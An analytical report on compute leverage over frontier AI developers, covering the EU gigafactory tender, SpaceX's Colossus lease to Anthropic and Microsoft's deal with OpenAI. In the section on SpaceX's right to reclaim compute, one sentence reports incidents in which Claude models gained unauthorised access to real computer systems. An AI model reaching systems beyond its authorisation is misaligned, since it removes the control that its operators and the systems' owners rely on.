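The call has two lots, one for four medium-scale gigafactories and one for three large-scale ones. Each gigafactory would grow in two phases, and the phase 2 minimum includes the chips from phase 1. The figures come from EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026), and the last column shows their totals.

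| | Medium-scale (Lot 1), each of 4 | Large-scale (Lot 2), each of 3 | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum H100-equivalents, phase 1 | 25,000 | 40,000 | 220,000 |
| Minimum H100-equivalents, phase 2 | 75,000 | 100,000 | 600,000 |
| Minimum power, phase 2 | 120 MW | 150 MW | 930 MW |
| EU money, phase 1 | €100 million | €200 million | €1 billion |
| EU money, phase 2 (upper limit) | €400 million | €800 million | €4 billion |

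Only the €1 billion for phase 1 is a firm commitment. The €4 billion depends on the EU's budget for 2028–2034, which the EU institutions are still negotiating, and on a successor to EuroHPC JU. With national governments matching every euro, public spending could reach €10 billion. EuroHPC JU expects private investors to add more than €20 billion.

Even the amounts in the table are ceilings. If $K$ is what a consortium spends on computing equipment, the EU pays

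$$P_{\text{EU}} = \min(0.17\,K,\ \text{ceiling})$$

A large-scale gigafactory that opened with the minimum of 40,000 H100-equivalents would not receive the full €200 million the EU is offering in phase 1. At the previous section's prices and the efficiency of Colossus 2, computing equipment costs roughly €19,000 per H100-equivalent, or €770 million for the gigafactory. The EU's 17% would be €130 million. To receive the full amount, the consortium would have to install about 61,000 H100-equivalents, and more if chips get cheaper by 2028. Adding capacity beyond that would not increase the EU's phase 1 payment.

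If national governments match the €130 million, public bodies would pay €260 million over five years, or €52 million a year. Owning and running 40,000 H100-equivalents costs about €250 million a year at Epoch AI's rate of $8.5 billion per gigawatt. Public money would cover about a fifth of that, and the operator would need other customers for the rest. This share would be about the same for any gigafactory below the ceiling, because the public payments and the operator's costs both grow with the amount of equipment.

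At $2 per H100-equivalent per hour, the commercial price used earlier, €52 million a year would rent about 9% of the gigafactory. At $0.82, roughly the break-even price for the owner of a very large site, it would rent 21%. If public users got the same shares of all seven gigafactories at their phase 1 minimum, they would have between 19,000 and 46,000 H100-equivalents. JUPITER, the German supercomputer that EuroHPC JU uses as its benchmark, has about 24,000.

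The real amount could well be lower, because public bodies are buying managed services, which cost more than bare chips. In the first contract for a large-scale gigafactory, 60% of the public computing time goes to development platforms, where researchers can build and train models without maintaining the machines. The other 40% goes to finished services, such as document analysis or access to ready-made models. For a medium-scale gigafactory, the split is even. The ready-made models may be commercial, so a frontier developer could sell to European public bodies through a gigafactory without renting any chips there.

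The tender does not create a laboratory. Europe has pursued plans for one separately, and the most concrete result so far is the EU's support for the EUROPA consortium's open-source model. A project like that could train its model in a gigafactory using the public share of computing time. EuroHPC JU requires operators to provide a single block of chips for exceptionally heavy public workloads, but only "on a best-efforts basis" and alongside the work of commercial customers.

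### Seven gigafactories beside one private site

The EU requires a gigafactory to have at least three to four times as many advanced processors as the most powerful European "AI factory", the EU's term for its public AI supercomputing centers. Frontier developers work at a larger scale than the public centers used for this comparison.

| Capacity | H100-equivalents | Compared with Colossus 2, late 2026 | Compared with OpenAI's fleet, end of 2025 |
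|---|---|---|---|
| One large-scale gigafactory, phase 2 minimum | 100,000 | 7% | 6% |
| All seven, phase 1 minimum | 220,000 | 15% | 13% |
| All seven, phase 2 minimum | 600,000 | 41% | 34% |
| All seven, minimum power filled with current chips | about 1.1 million | 74% | 63% |

OpenAI's fleet has grown since then, and 600,000 H100-equivalents would now probably be about a tenth of it.

The table includes the last row because the power minimums could support more H100-equivalents than the chip minimums require. A medium-scale gigafactory must have at least 120 MW of power and 75,000 H100-equivalents, or 1,600 watts for each. That is more than the 2022 H100 needs and nearly twice the roughly 850 watts per H100-equivalent at Colossus 2. EuroHPC JU expects consortia to install the newest chips available, and 930 MW of chips like those at Colossus 2 would supply about 1.1 million H100-equivalents.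 EuroHPC JU's definition of power seems to include cooling, which could reduce the total to around 900,000.

The budget supports the same conclusion. EuroHPC JU estimates that a gigafactory needs at least €4–5 billion of investment. At Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt, a 120 MW site costs about €4.0 billion and a 150 MW site about €5.0 billion. The 600,000 is therefore a minimum, and if phase 2 is funded, the programme's total will probably be closer to a million.

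If the EU signs the contracts in the spring of 2027, the first gigafactories have until the autumn of 2028 to open. Operators then get up to a year to expand after the phase 2 money arrives, so the gigafactories probably will not reach full size until 2029 or later. Epoch AI projects that by January 2028, Meta's Hyperion data center alone will have six times the minimum capacity required of all seven gigafactories combined.

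The sites' combined compute also overstates what a developer could rent for a large training run, which is limited to the free capacity at a single site. The rules don't require more than 75,000 H100-equivalents in one place. A large-scale project can reach its 100,000 by combining sites, including sites in different countries. At the end of 2025, 75,000 H100-equivalents would have been 6% of Anthropic's compute.

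### What public bodies can require

Every consortium needs a coordinator that is based in the EU, controlled from there, and leads the project in practice. Under EuroHPC JU's definition, control can come from majority ownership, vetoes, board seats, or commercial or financial links. An American cloud company or frontier developer therefore can't lead a bid, but it can join a consortium, because companies from any OECD country may take part. EuroHPC JU explains that what a gigafactory needs "might not be fully available in the EU market".

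The company that hosts the gigafactory also has to be established in the EU, and its staff or the coordinator's must run the critical systems from EU territory. Operating data has to stay in the EU under the law of a member state. These rules are meant to shield the sites from foreign laws that reach across borders, such as those that let another country's courts order the handover of data. But the chips are still American, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'* when the call opened, which leaves their supply subject to US export policy. Bidders have to plan for software under European control within four years of opening, but European chips are optional.

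Operators must screen everyone who asks for access to any part of the site, including capacity that a cloud company rents and resells. A Public Governance Body must approve an access agreement with a company from outside the EU in advance if the agreement might raise concerns about the EU's "strategic assets, interests, autonomy, or security". The body must also authorise major changes to a gigafactory's ownership, finances or purpose, and it monitors what types of users get access.

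Prior approval is the part of the tender that comes closest to giving governments leverage over a frontier developer. If OpenAI wanted to rent 50,000 H100-equivalents in a large-scale gigafactory, the governance body could in principle make approval conditional on European evaluators testing OpenAI's next model before release. But the grounds for refusal concern the EU's own security and autonomy, and using them to regulate a company's products would probably invite a legal challenge. OpenAI could also easily do without the chips, which would have equaled about 3% of its fleet at the end of 2025 and would be a smaller share now. A refusal would hurt the gigafactory's operator much more, since it could lose the tenant for half its site.

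The leverage inequality gives the same result. A gigafactory's operator is a private consortium with debts to service, so it has no reason to rent to OpenAI below the market price. The discounts in the tender go to the public buyers. Without a discount, the gap in value to the developer between the gigafactory and its outside option is close to zero in a normal market, so the developer would go elsewhere in response to almost any condition. The gap would widen in a shortage, but the operator could take most of it as higher rent before the governance body set any conditions.

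None of the conditions deal with how a customer trains, tests or releases its models. The project has to comply with the EU's AI Act, but a developer that sells its models in Europe must comply wherever it trains them.

EuroHPC JU rejects any bid that fails its eligibility conditions on the coordinator's nationality or the number of chips. Experts score the plans for screening users and for public oversight as award criteria, along with much else. A bidder with a thin plan for screening would presumably lose points but stay in the competition.

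### The exemption for anchor customers

The strictest rules have a large exception for anchor customers that consortia sign up themselves. These can include what the tender calls "global service providers" and hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. They can run their part of the site independently, and the services they sell from it are exempt from the conditions on sovereignty and on keeping data in the EU. The operator must still prevent leaks and unauthorised access in the underlying infrastructure, and the screening of final users still covers the hyperscaler's share.

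EuroHPC JU gives commercial reasons for this. It says cloud companies can help a gigafactory open on time and cover its costs, particularly in phase 1. It describes the arrangement as transitional. Bidders may start with a few large customers, but they need a "clear, proportionate and time-bound strategy" for bringing in more of Europe's AI companies, researchers and industry. They also have to explain how they would manage the risk of depending on a few customers.

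Open Future argues that the customers big enough to make a gigafactory viable will probably include the companies whose dominance it is supposed to reduce. Its essay cites a European Commission impact assessment for another law, which found that data center owners in Europe often lease new capacity to Amazon, Microsoft and Google because those leases bring a faster return on investment. Open Future also argues that by building very large sites before the customers exist, the EU is betting that European AI will need computing at that scale, and pushing it in that direction.

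The first objection looks hard to answer. If public purchases pay a fifth of the cost, a gigafactory with 40,000 H100-equivalents needs about €200 million a year from other customers. One hyperscaler could commit to that whole amount. Dozens of start-ups might manage it together, but lenders would be harder to convince, and the operator needs their loans before construction starts. By the time European demand arrives, the hyperscaler may already hold a long lease on the space.

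The second risk, empty sites, is less worrying while chips are scarce. Chip rental prices were rising in early 2026, so an operator with working chips would probably have found tenants. The sites are more likely to fill up with work from American companies than to stand empty. That would not ease Open Future's concern, but it would at least keep the sites solvent.

The exemption adds another layer between governments and the frontier developers they want to influence. If Microsoft, one of OpenAI's main suppliers, became the anchor customer of a gigafactory, OpenAI could use the site as Microsoft's customer, without a contract with the operator. OpenAI would still be screened as a final user, and the governance body might still object, but Microsoft would set the terms of OpenAI's access.

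One possible limit on this is that the coordinator must stay under EU control for the whole life of the contract, and the definition of control includes commercial links. A coordinator that earned most of its income from one American tenant might arguably fail this test, but it is unclear whether anyone would enforce it against a site with no other large customer.

### The bids so far

The original deadline for bids was 12 November 2026. On 22 October the Commission moved it to 3 December after receiving no bids, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The absence of bids is weak evidence of a lack of interest, since three weeks remained before the original deadline and consortia tend to submit at the last moment.

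On 5 November the bid deadline for the medium-scale gigafactories moved again, to 4 February 2027, to give member states time to finish their national budgets and commit funds. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026), the official notice, kept the 3 December deadline for the large-scale ones. No count of the bids appears to have become public in the two days since that deadline.

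Several groups had announced their plans beforehand. Economía Digital's *La candidatura española para la gigafactoría europea de IA* (2026) lists the telecom company Telefónica, the builder ACS, the bank Santander and the AI company Multiverse Computing as members of the Spanish consortium. SETT, a state-owned technology investor, and the government of Catalonia also belong to it. Segre's *Aprovada la venda del sòl per a la gigafactoria d'IA* (2026) reports that in November the Catalan authorities approved the sale of more than 132,000 square metres of land for the project in Móra la Nova, and that the consortium had until 3 December to submit its bid. Because the consortium includes two public bodies, Spain might get a say as an owner, which the tender doesn't give the EU.

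Spain is another example of how uncertain phase 2 is. Together, Spain and Portugal have committed €200 million for phase 1, exactly the national contribution required for a large-scale gigafactory. For phase 2, Spain had secured only €50 million by October, and the two governments had no agreement on the project, according to Economía Digital's *España y Portugal, sin acuerdo para la gigafactoría europea de IA* (2026). The EU would offer up to €400 million to expand a medium-scale gigafactory and €800 million to expand a large-scale one, but national governments must at least match what it gives. Spain's €50 million alone would therefore bring in at most €50 million from the EU. Governments can raise their contributions later, and Spain has more reason to than most because no country in its lot had reserved less for phase 2, according to Economía Digital's *Así va la carrera europea por la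 gigafactoría de IA* (2026).

AI Gigafactory Northern is a Nordic and Baltic project by Nokia, the telecom company Telia, the cloud companies Nscale and Verda, and Skeleton. Stan (2026) reported in November, in *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*, that the companies plan to link sites in Finland, Estonia and Latvia with a fourth in Sweden, at a location not yet chosen. The tender's rules require one of these sites to reach 75,000 H100-equivalents alone, and the EU divides its purchases among host countries according to the number of chips at each site. Four linked sites may suit inference and smaller projects well enough, but the distances between them would be a handicap for one very large training run.

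Germany has several contenders. When the call opened, Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Digitale Souveränität* named Deutsche Telekom and Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the retail group that owns Lidl. Polarise, a cloud company in Düsseldorf, announced in August that it planned to bid as part of a consortium (Polarise, 2026). The construction company Hochtief was preparing a separate bid in October, according to *Bericht* (2026), a summary of reporting by the newspaper Handelsblatt.

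None of the companies named in these bids is a frontier developer. A frontier developer could still be involved as a future customer, because bidders have to show evidence of demand, such as letters of intent or signed contracts, in their confidential tenders. But OpenAI and Anthropic seem unlikely to want a gigafactory for training, given the size of the sites and their opening dates.

Serving European customers is a better reason for a developer to use a gigafactory. Ministries and regulated companies may insist on models that run in the EU under EU law. A gigafactory would meet that requirement and provide a public buyer that is already paying for AI services. To win those sales, a developer might accept conditions on how its models run and what testing evidence it must supply. The public bodies' influence would then come from their procurement budgets, and they could use it in any European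 data center that met the same standards.

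## SpaceX's Colossus data centers and their tenant Anthropic

The closest thing so far to a test of what the owner of a frontier-scale site can demand from a frontier developer is a deal between two companies, with no government involved. In May 2026 Anthropic rented all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data center owned by Elon Musk's SpaceX, whose SpaceXAI business develops the competing Grok models. Musk then said publicly that SpaceX could take the compute back if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity, a more sweeping condition than any in the EU's gigafactory tender. Colossus 1 has at least twice the compute the EU requires of its largest gigafactories.

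### The deal

SpaceX and Anthropic announced the agreement on 6 May. Anthropic said in *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* that it would get more than 300 MW of capacity and over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs within the month. It planned to use them to serve paying Claude subscribers, so the work would be mostly inference. It also doubled some usage limits the same day.

According to SpaceXAI's *New Compute Partnership with Anthropic* (2026), the site has a mix of H100, H200 and GB200 chips. An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent and a GB200 as much more, but SpaceXAI did not give the number of each. The total would be about 220,000 H100-equivalents if almost none of the chips were GB200s, and about 290,000 if a fifth of them were.

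The price became public two weeks later, when SpaceX filed to go public. Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a lower fee in May and June, and either side could leave on 90 days' notice. The total would come to nearly $45 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026).

By then the deal also covered GPUs at the newer Colossus 2. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, an amended share prospectus from early June, puts the total at about 325,000 GPUs across the two sites. If the additional 105,000 were GB200s, like the first chips at Colossus 2, Anthropic was renting 490,000–550,000 H100-equivalents. At $1.25 billion a month, that is $3.10–$3.50 per H100-equivalent per hour, compared with about $1.95 in 2024. Rising market prices explain some of the difference, but SpaceX was clearly not offering a discount.

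SpaceX had capacity to spare because it had moved the training of Grok to Colossus 2. Bloomberg later reported another reason. According to *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026), SpaceX had run into delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centers. Both accounts could be true, and in either case SpaceX had a finished site with no better use for it when Anthropic urgently needed chips.

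Anthropic accepted some embarrassment as well as the price. Musk had spent two years calling the company "Misanthropic". The programmer Willison (2026) points out in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* that the site also had a poor environmental reputation. Its gas turbines had at first run without Clean Air Act permits, and Willison cites credible reports linking the site to more hospital admissions.

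### Three years or 180 days

In late May, Musk said Anthropic's lease ran for 180 days, not three years as it had appeared, and that either side could end it on 90 days' notice. "The short term was our request, not Anthropic's," he wrote in a post quoted in The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*. He promised Anthropic a "reasonable off-ramp" but warned that SpaceX might need the compute back if supplies got very tight.

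SpaceX's first public filing gave no minimum period for the Anthropic deal. *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term* (Malik, 2026) reports that the company amended the filing on 1 June to add an initial term of three months. After that, either side could give 90 days' notice. Together these periods come to about 180 days, so Musk may have been describing the same minimum. The Next Web understood him to mean that nobody could give notice until the 180 days were over.

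On either reading, the payments would run until May 2029 at the latest, and neither company had promised to stay that long. The Next Web valued a six-month deal at no more than $7.5 billion, a sixth of the headline figure.

The short notice period also helped SpaceX keep the contracts private. On 29 May, staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) asked whether SpaceX had considered making them public. Companies generally have to file a contract if their business substantially depends on it. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a newsletter article that compares the two companies' filings, quotes SpaceX's argument that it did not depend on Anthropic, because either side could leave on 90 days' notice and other customers would readily take the capacity.

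Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX, Adding It Up* dates the agreement to 3 May, so the 180 days ended on 30 October. Neither company left, and they had already replaced the terms with larger and longer ones. By late September, the maximum Anthropic might spend had reached $84.5 billion, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026), a Chinese report based on Reuters. The maximum was $120.5 billion when Anthropic published its share prospectus on 26 October.

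Under the new terms quoted by Cape Fear Advisors, Anthropic would pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX had delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected in December. The deal now consists of two agreements, and neither side can cancel them during their initial periods, which end in January and March 2027. After those periods, the 90 days' notice applies again. If SpaceX gave notice as early as possible, Anthropic would lose the first part of the capacity by early April and the rest by the end of May.

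SpaceX had insisted on a short lease so that it could take the chips back, but within five months it agreed not to do so before 2027 in return for much more rent.

### The right to reclaim the compute

Musk said SpaceX could take its chips back if a tenant's AI engaged in "actions that harm humanity". This condition is the only part of the deal that resembles a government's reason for wanting leverage. Shortly after the announcement, Musk wrote that he had spent a lot of time the previous week with senior people at Anthropic to learn how they made sure Claude was good for humanity, and that he was impressed. He compared the lease to SpaceX launching its competitors' satellites, and said SpaceX would supply AI companies that were taking the right steps.

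No public document shows that this right is in the contract. Neither company's announcement mentions it. SpaceX's June prospectus describes the agreement's price, term and notice provisions and Anthropic's ownership of its models and data, but not this right. The cancellation terms that Cape Fear Advisors quotes from Anthropic's prospectus cover only time and notice. Cloud companies often reserve the right to suspend customers who break their usage rules, so the unpublished terms could include a similar right. If they don't, Musk's post is a statement of intent, and SpaceX would probably breach the agreement if it acted on the post before it was free to give notice.

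For most of 2026, it hardly mattered whether SpaceX had a separate right to cut Anthropic off for causing harm. Under the June terms, SpaceX could give 90 days' notice from August for any reason, so a separate right would only have let it act faster. The right matters more now because neither side can give notice until January. If Anthropic released a dangerous model this month, SpaceX could remove it from the chips quickly only if the contract contains such a right.

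Musk did not define harm, name an evaluator or describe a way to appeal. Willison assumed that Musk would decide, and called the arrangement a new supply chain risk for Anthropic. Nobody inside SpaceX could easily overrule such a decision, because Musk holds about 82% of the shareholder votes, according to the June prospectus. The only known assessment is the round of meetings that impressed Musk.

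Anthropic would therefore find it hard to comply with the condition even if it wanted to. A developer can plan for a rule requiring an outside laboratory to test each model before release, but it has little control over its landlord's opinion, which in this case has already changed at least once. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026) reports that by November Musk was publicly criticising Claude again, while SpaceX stood to receive up to $120.5 billion.

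There is no public sign that SpaceX has used the right or threatened to use it, though it had at least one occasion to consider doing so. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Musk may not have thought that these incidents harmed humanity. Either way, they evidently did not deter SpaceX from working with Anthropic, since the two companies expanded their agreements in October.

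### How much of Anthropic's compute comes from SpaceX

SpaceX's leverage over Anthropic depends on how much of Anthropic's compute would be lost if SpaceX cut off access. Neither company discloses that share, but there are two ways to estimate it. The first is to compare chip counts. Anthropic had about 1.19 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, not counting the SpaceX chips.

The second compares spending. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, including $5.0 billion on short-term compute. Anthropic does not name the supplier. SpaceX received almost exactly the same amount that quarter from "Customer B", which Bloomberg has reported is Anthropic. So SpaceX probably accounted for about half of Anthropic's spending on compute. Its share of the compute itself was smaller because,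 according to Anthropic, short-term compute costs significantly more than compute bought under multi-year contracts. The last two rows of the table assume that it costs between 1.5 and 2 times as much.

| Period | What SpaceX supplied | Estimated share of Anthropic's compute |
|---|---|---|
| May 2026, Colossus 1 alone | 220,000–290,000 H100-equivalents | 16–20% |
| Summer 2026, June terms | 490,000–550,000 H100-equivalents | 29–32% |
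| Third quarter of 2026 | $5.0 billion of $9.9 billion spent | 34–41% |
| Full delivery, due December 2026 | $9.3 billion a quarter, beside about $5.2 billion for other long-term contracts | 47–54% |

The first two rows are probably too high, since Anthropic's other suppliers must have added some chips after December 2025. If they had added 50% more by the summer, SpaceX's share under the June terms would have been 22–24%. The last row is the least certain, because the $5.2 billion comes from Anthropic's schedule of commitments for the fourth quarter, which leaves out leases that hadn't started and any compute Anthropic buys without a commitment.

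Even allowing for large errors, SpaceX has become one of Anthropic's largest suppliers, and perhaps the largest. If the price per chip hasn't changed since June, $3.1 billion a month would buy 1.2–1.4 million H100-equivalents, about as many as Anthropic's whole fleet had a year earlier. That would use most of the capacity at the two Colossus sites and leave little for SpaceX's other customers and its own models. So the price has probably risen, or SpaceX is adding chips quickly.

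### How fast Anthropic could replace it

Anthropic has been signing contracts with nearly every seller of compute. The table combines its own announcements, figures from a draft of its prospectus that Parekh (2026) summarised in *AI* in October, and later deals. The companies measured some agreements in money and others in power, and a gigawatt is roughly 0.7–1.2 million H100-equivalents.

| Supplier | Size of the commitment | Timing or condition |
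|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Up to 5 GW, $110 billion | Nearly 1 GW of it by the end of 2026 |
| Google | $111 billion for cloud services | A 5 GW agreement with Google and Broadcom starts in 2027 |
| Broadcom | More than $160 billion of Google's TPU chips | As above |
| Microsoft | $31 billion | Cloud capacity on Azure |
| AMD | Up to 2 GW | First gigawatt in the first half of 2027 |
| Nscale and Lambda | Up to $86 billion | Partly dependent on financing and leases |
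| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Either side can give notice from early 2027 |

Anthropic is also arranging its own data centers under a plan called Anthropic Direct. Partners would find the land and power and run the buildings, and Anthropic would lease the chips. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) puts the rent on such leases at $125.2 billion over five years. According to the prospectus, Anthropic is doing this because Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell it compute while competing with it, and could put their own needs first. Anthropic has also spent years on software that distributes work across chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, partly to depend less on any single supplier. This software makes it easier for Anthropic to leave any landlord, including SpaceX.

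If Anthropic lost only Colossus 1, it could replace that compute fairly quickly. The nearly 1 GW it expects from Amazon by the end of 2026 should provide several times as much. But Anthropic was already counting on the Amazon capacity for growth, so losing Colossus 1 would mean slower growth or tighter limits for its customers.

Replacing everything SpaceX supplies would take much longer. AMD's first gigawatt and Google's first deliveries might arrive around the time SpaceX could leave, but they could also be delayed. Anthropic's amended prospectus lists $895.4 billion of commitments. Cape Fear Advisors notes that $213.8 billion of that depends on conditions such as a supplier's financing or permits, or on arrangements that can still end early. Anthropic expects to pay nearly all of the $213.8 billion after September 2027. If SpaceX gave notice in January or March, the notice would therefore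 take effect several months before much of the replacement capacity is due.

The delay could be longer if builders can't borrow. Musk wrote in October that lenders had almost entirely stopped funding companies whose income depends on AI data centers. His claim is weak evidence because SpaceX benefits if its customers believe it. But Anthropic warns in its filing that if a supplier has trouble getting financing, the capacity Anthropic has ordered could be delayed or reduced.

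Building a new data center is an option only for companies that can do it very quickly. SpaceX says it brought the first part of Colossus 1 online in 122 days and the first part of Colossus 2 in 91, compared with about two years for a typical new 100 MW site. Anthropic probably could not count on building that quickly.

### Other tenants

SpaceX has rented compute to several other developers. *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute* (Kowalski, 2026) reported in November that Google pays SpaceX $920 million a month, despite having an enormous fleet of its own chips. If SpaceX had not supplied all the promised GPUs by 30 September, Google could have cancelled after a one-month grace period or taken fewer GPUs for a lower fee. After the end of 2026, either side can leave the deal with 90 days' notice.

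Smaller developers have also signed deals with SpaceX, including Reflection AI, which agreed to pay $150 million a month through 2029, or $6.3 billion in total (Constantin, 2026, *SpaceX Reflection AI deal*).

SpaceX asked for much more from Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. In April, SpaceX agreed to supply Anysphere with GPUs. In return, the two companies would work together to improve Grok, and SpaceX expected access to valuable data on how programmers use Cursor. SpaceX also got the option to buy Anysphere for $60 billion, and would owe Anysphere $10 billion if it decided not to. SpaceX exercised the option within months.

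Anysphere's deal with SpaceX shows that an owner of compute can get a say in what a developer builds. SpaceX had to promise an enormous sum for that say, so the deal looks more like an acquisition than a landlord imposing terms. But it is the only case where SpaceX demonstrably asked for something other than rent.

### Rent or influence

Anthropic signed with a direct competitor whose owner had insulted it, at a high price and with no guarantee beyond about six months, and it expected the chips within weeks. The optimistic reading for a public landlord is that a government with an empty site of the same size would surely have found a tenant in May 2026.

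That government could also have charged Anthropic less in exchange for conditions. Anthropic was paying about $15 billion a year under the June terms. At $2 per H100-equivalent per hour, the same capacity would have cost about $9 billion. If the government had charged $9 billion, it could have attached conditions that cost Anthropic up to $6 billion a year, and SpaceX's offer would still have been no better. Pre-release testing would cost a small fraction of that, and delaying a major model by a few weeks might also have cost less than $6 billion.

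To give a government leverage, a public site would have had to be finished and empty when the shortage came. SpaceX had such a site because its own plans had changed. A government that needed an anchor customer to finance construction would have signed the lease long before, when the developer had more alternatives and could have refused the conditions.

What SpaceX did with its position is the best evidence for the pessimistic reading. It got a great deal of money and the right to leave early but, as far as outsiders can tell, no say in how Anthropic trains, tests or releases its models. The June prospectus specifically leaves ownership of the models and data with the customer.

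SpaceX also came to depend on the rent. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that in the second quarter its AI business had an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $2.56 billion, of which $1.6 billion came from the new cloud agreements. In the third quarter, Customer B supplied 34.5% of the whole company's revenue, and SpaceX made its first profit since its shares began trading, mainly thanks to AI, according to Parekh. An owner in this position would think hard before evicting a tenant over a matter of principle, since it would lose $3.1 billion for each month without a replacement.

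Finding another tenant might not take many months, however. SpaceX told the SEC that it could easily find other customers, and Musk says that Google wants more compute. Both statements served SpaceX's interests, but they fit other evidence of a compute shortage. While the shortage lasts, SpaceX can threaten to end the deal because it would lose little, whereas Anthropic would struggle to replace the chips. In a glut, Anthropic would have the stronger position, because it could move to a cheaper supplier and leave SpaceX with two very expensive sites.

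It is also unclear whether SpaceX ever asked Anthropic for anything besides money. SpaceX was about to sell shares and wanted revenue to show investors, so its silence on training and testing is weak evidence of how Anthropic would have responded to an owner that made demands about them. SpaceX now supplies a large share of Anthropic's compute, which suggests that such an owner could have won some concessions. That owner's best opportunity would come between January and the middle of 2027, when SpaceX can give notice again and most of Anthropic's replacement capacity is still under construction.

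## Microsoft as OpenAI's main supplier of compute

Microsoft gained leverage over OpenAI long before SpaceX's lease to Anthropic, and no other supplier has had as much over a frontier developer. It was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider for more than five years, and during that time it also became a major investor and acquired rights to OpenAI's models. Since January 2025 Microsoft has given up most of its exclusivity but kept many of its other rights, so the case helps distinguish the leverage a supplier gains by providing compute from the leverage it gains by other means.

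### Exclusive provider, 2019 to 2024

Microsoft won OpenAI as a customer by charging it less than its services were worth. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, described the early arrangement as a loss leader that he hoped would bring a marketing benefit, Piedmont Exedra (2026) reported from the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. Even then, Microsoft staff worried in internal emails that OpenAI would leave for Amazon and disparage Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, according to Windows Central.

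Microsoft gained lasting rights to OpenAI's technology by investing in the company. In July 2019 it invested $1 billion, and OpenAI agreed to move its services to Azure. OpenAI (2019) called Microsoft its "exclusive cloud provider" and its preferred partner for selling its technology. But OpenAI intended to license only some of what it built before artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it described as a system that could master a field to the level of a world expert, and master more fields than any one person. Microsoft's rights might therefore end just as OpenAI's technology became most valuable, and the two companies were still bargaining over this in 2025.

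Microsoft invested another $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, according to Quartz (2026). Each round included terms on technology, and in 2020 Microsoft also got an exclusive licence to GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading language model.

In his testimony, Nadella explained why he wanted rights as well as payment for compute. Microsoft couldn't build one supercomputer for itself and another for OpenAI, so it had to divert scarce compute from its own AI teams. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, reported that he called the investment a "one-way door" and said Microsoft was taking "a massive dependency on OpenAI". In an email from April 2022, he wrote that he didn't want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. IBM had let Microsoft supply the operating system for its personal computers, and Microsoft ended up with the more valuable business.

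The limits of Microsoft's position became clear in November 2023, when OpenAI's nonprofit board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had no advance notice and never got a clear explanation, according to The Next Web. Microsoft then offered jobs to all of OpenAI's employees, and a few days later Altman was back in charge. The offer was credible because Microsoft had the resources for those employees to work with. "We have the people, we have the compute, we have the data," Nadella boasted that year, as quoted in Gulf News' *Microsoft boss 'proud' of profit-making OpenAI investment*.

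During the crisis Altman and others at OpenAI also asked for Nadella's views on new directors. GeekWire reports that he objected to two candidates with ties to Google and Amazon, and that one person he suggested, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, later joined the board. Nadella said the board could have ignored him. It had the formal right to, but it had just lost most of its bargaining power and so had good reason to listen.

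### How the exclusivity ended

The first change came on 21 January 2025, the day OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank announced Stargate, a $500 billion plan for data centers. Microsoft (2025) said in *Microsoft and OpenAI evolve partnership to drive the next phase of AI* that it had replaced its exclusivity on new capacity with a right of first refusal, which let it claim any new order before OpenAI went to another supplier. It had also "approved" OpenAI's plans to build more capacity, mainly for research and training, so OpenAI had evidently needed its permission.

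In return, OpenAI made a large new commitment to use Azure, and Microsoft kept its main commercial rights until 2030. Microsoft could use OpenAI's models in its own products, each company shared revenue with the other, and Azure remained the only cloud for OpenAI's API, which lets other companies' software use the models.

OpenAI won back much more freedom in October 2025, when it converted its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose. Microsoft supported the conversion, and *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* (Microsoft, 2025) sets out the new terms. Microsoft lost its right of first refusal. OpenAI could now develop some products with other companies, run products other than its API on any cloud, and sell API access to American national security agencies on any cloud.

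Under the deal, Microsoft held about 27% of the new company, a stake worth roughly $135 billion, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products now ran until 2032 and covered models built after AGI. It would still be up to OpenAI to declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration before Microsoft lost its revenue share and API exclusivity. The panel protected Microsoft from an early or self-serving declaration, though Microsoft had no vote.

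Microsoft's remaining exclusivity soon constrained OpenAI. In February 2026 OpenAI announced a partnership with Amazon, and the same day OpenAI (2026) confirmed in a joint statement with Microsoft that Azure was still the only host for "stateless" APIs, which handle each request without memory of earlier ones. Amazon and OpenAI were building a "stateful" service, which keeps track of what an AI agent has done. Microsoft's exclusivity therefore did not cover it, according to *OpenAI Tracks Agent States on AWS*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Microsoft would still get a share of the revenue from sales through other clouds.

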